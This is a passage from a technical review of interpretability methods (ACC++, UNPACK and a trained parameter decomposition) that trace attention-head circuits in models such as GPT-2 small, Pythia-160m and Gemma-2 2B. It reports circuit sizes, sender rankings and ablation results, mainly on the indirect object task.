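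Finally, ACC++ removes candidate signals in order of rank, recalculating the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. In the indirect object experiments, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. For the last token of a 16-token sentence, the threshold is about 0.16, while a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token a weight of 0.06. Because ACC++ keeps removing signals until the attention weight falls, it can find redundant senders that tests of one sender at a time miss.

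The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. These are the average sizes for one indirect object sentence:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160m | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most ACC++ signals use a single direction, and its circuits match the known ones about as well as ACC's do. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but small size is not evidence that a circuit is correct.

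ACC++ also uses one QK matrix per head for models with rotary position embeddings, rotating the token vectors before applying the matrix. This is exact as long as the query and key matrices have full rank, as they do in the models tested. It does not give rotary models a single composition score, because the sender's output must be rotated by an amount that depends on its position.

By construction, removing the selected signals pushes the calculated attention weight below the threshold, but this does not show whether the model's answer depends on that attention. On the indirect object task, ablating some of the signals changed performance substantially, while ablating random signals had much weaker effects. ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so its routes through MLPs are incomplete.

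### One head, two word orders

ACC++ produces a circuit for every sentence, so it can show whether a model always solves a task the same way. The researchers traced indirect object sentences with the two names in either order and in 15 wordings. They represented each circuit as a set of edges with their directions and grouped the circuits by how many of these they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names in the prompt. In one group, the right answer was the first name ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to"), and in the other it was the second ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). In Pythia-160m, the circuits formed more, smaller groups based on the prompt's wording.

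Many signals in GPT-2 small are the same for both orders of the names, but those that reach the queries of head 9.9 differ. They arrive at the same token, "to", but point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). This fits the finding in *Talking Heads* that scaling component 8.10.1 up or down made 9.9 avoid either the first name or the second. A composition score cannot capture this difference because it has no sign and is the same for every sentence.

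A language model labelled each signal by describing the texts that activate it most. When the answer comes second, four heads write a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly". Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the answer comes first, the labels describe more general cues about sentence structure.

The labels are weaker evidence than the groups. Another language model judged whether each label fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. Labels passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, but a label that passes could still be vague or partly wrong. An intervention could test the proposed difference between the word orders directly, by giving head 9.9 the signal from one order on a sentence in the other order and checking whether the head's attention moves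 to the wrong name.

The researchers found a similar pattern across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers call this result suggestive because four languages give only six pairs to compare.

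### Naming the query, key and value routes

ACC++ explains where a head attends but not what it moves, so it leaves out V-composition. UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (May 2026), covers the query, key and value inputs in one backward pass through the recorded activations.

UNPACK takes what each head and MLP adds directly to the logit of the answer and distributes it as credit. It first divides a head's credit among the tokens the head attended to, then among the earlier parts of the model that supplied the query, the key and the value. It repeats this until all the credit has reached the token embeddings. MLPs can be handled the same way because each neuron works like a key that the input may match, with a fixed value that the neuron writes. The output is a list of complete paths, each labelled with the kind of composition at every step.

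Starting from a chosen head instead of the answer gives a list of that head's senders. The researchers did this in GPT-2 small for 100 indirect object sentences, leaving out heads in layer 0:

| Receiver and input | Expected sender | Found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, queries | S-inhibition heads | 100% | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads, values | Duplicate-token heads | 95% | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads, values | Induction heads | 96% | 2 |
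| Induction heads, keys | Previous-token heads | 98% | 3 |

Wang and colleagues had found all of these connections by path patching. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues had missed two of them, the connections to the values of S-inhibition heads.

UNPACK also ranked duplicate-token heads among the top senders to the queries of induction heads in every trace, with a median rank of 1. With layer 0 excluded, 3.0 is the only duplicate-token head on Wang and colleagues' list. But when Wang and colleagues patched the queries of the induction heads, the effect was not significant. The two results are compatible if 3.0 makes up a large part of the query but the attention pattern would be much the same without it. When UNPACK divides credit among senders, it uses their contributions to the attended token's score without comparing them with contributions to other tokens' scores, so it may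 also credit contributions that the softmax cancels. An edge ablation that removed 3.0 from the queries of 5.5 would show whether 5.5's attention pattern depends on 3.0.

UNPACK assigns a third of the credit to each of the three inputs in advance, so it can rank the senders to one input, but its totals cannot show which input matters most. Path patching did show this for the S-inhibition heads, whose values mattered more than their keys. MLPs and early heads also get a lot of credit from UNPACK because many paths run through them. The expected senders stand out once the researcher looks at the right input, which requires knowing what to look for.

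For head 8.6 on one sentence, the strongest path into the values starts at the second "John" and goes through the first MLP but no earlier head, so a composition score for pairs of heads would miss it. The next two strongest paths go through induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

The researchers compared a related score with ablations in five Pythia models. For each head and MLP, they added up its contributions to all later attention layers, then removed its output from the inputs of those layers and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Among heads and MLPs in the same layer, the average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model. The score therefore predicts which senders matter overall. The experiment did not cut individual edges or test queries, keys and values separately, so it does not show whether the score identifies the right routes.

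### Static and data-dependent strength

Singular value decomposition always gives perpendicular components and treats each head separately. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead train a decomposition that splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, which can extend across all the heads in a layer. A second network predicts how causally important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (removable without changing the output) to 1 (necessary). During training, the researchers remove many combinations of the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant, including combinations chosen to damage the output as much as possible.

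This allows them to separate what the weights permit from what happens on a particular text. Let query subcomponent $q$ read along the unit direction $r_q$ and write the vector $w_q$ into query space, and let key subcomponent $k$ do the same with $r_k$ and $w_k$. For a head attending from $i$ to $j$, with the rotation $P_{i-j}$ from the rotary position embedding,

$$\text{static strength} = w_q^\top P_{i-j}\, w_k, \qquad \text{data-dependent strength} = (r_q \cdot x_i)\,\left(w_q^\top P_{i-j}\, w_k\right)\,(r_k \cdot x_j)$$

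The data-dependent strengths of all pairs add up to the attention score. The static strength is the part that changes only with distance. It is calculated from the weights, but the researchers also multiply it by the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation on real text to show whether the pair normally raises or lowers attention.

In one case, an ablation supported a prediction based on static strength. Subcomponents 1.attn.q:316 and 1.attn.k:329, in attention layer 1, interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Each is important on more than 96% of tokens, according to the second network. Ablating 1.attn.q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend there, while ablating any other query subcomponent did not visibly change average attention.

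Subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs such as "seem", but it is usually causally important only if a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. This is probably because its strongest partners, by static strength, are 1.attn.k:218, which responds to "it", and 1.attn.k:485, which responds mainly to "there". In "it was", the query subcomponent and 1.attn.k:218 are both active. In "he was", neither partner is active, so the data-dependent strength is small and the head's attention hardly changes. The same happens in an induction head when its query matches no key.

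The pair sometimes directs attention from a verb to a grammatically unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so even a strong data-dependent interaction can be useless for the model's prediction.

Causal importance is a prediction about ablations, and an imperfect one. When Bushnaq and colleagues scaled every subcomponent by its predicted importance, the model's loss on ordinary text rose from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training compute. To confirm the account of 1.attn.q:308, they would need to ablate it on sentences with "it was" and "he was" and compare the effects on attention and on the next word, because an average over ordinary text could easily hide an effect that occurs on few tokens. The pairs in these examples also connect the query and key sides of a single layer. Bushnaq and colleagues left interactions between different attention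 layers, which composition scores measure, for later work.

They also built circuits for single prompts and found that small ones can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping a circuit of 150 subcomponents and removing the rest raised this to 1.000, but removing only the most damaging combination of the rest lowered it to 0.443. So some of the discarded subcomponents raise the probability and others lower it. Circuits selected without testing against damaging combinations were much smaller and easier to interpret, and often did the task better than the model itself. A circuit from ACC++ or UNPACK could be tested the same way, by ablating different combinations of the edges it leaves out.
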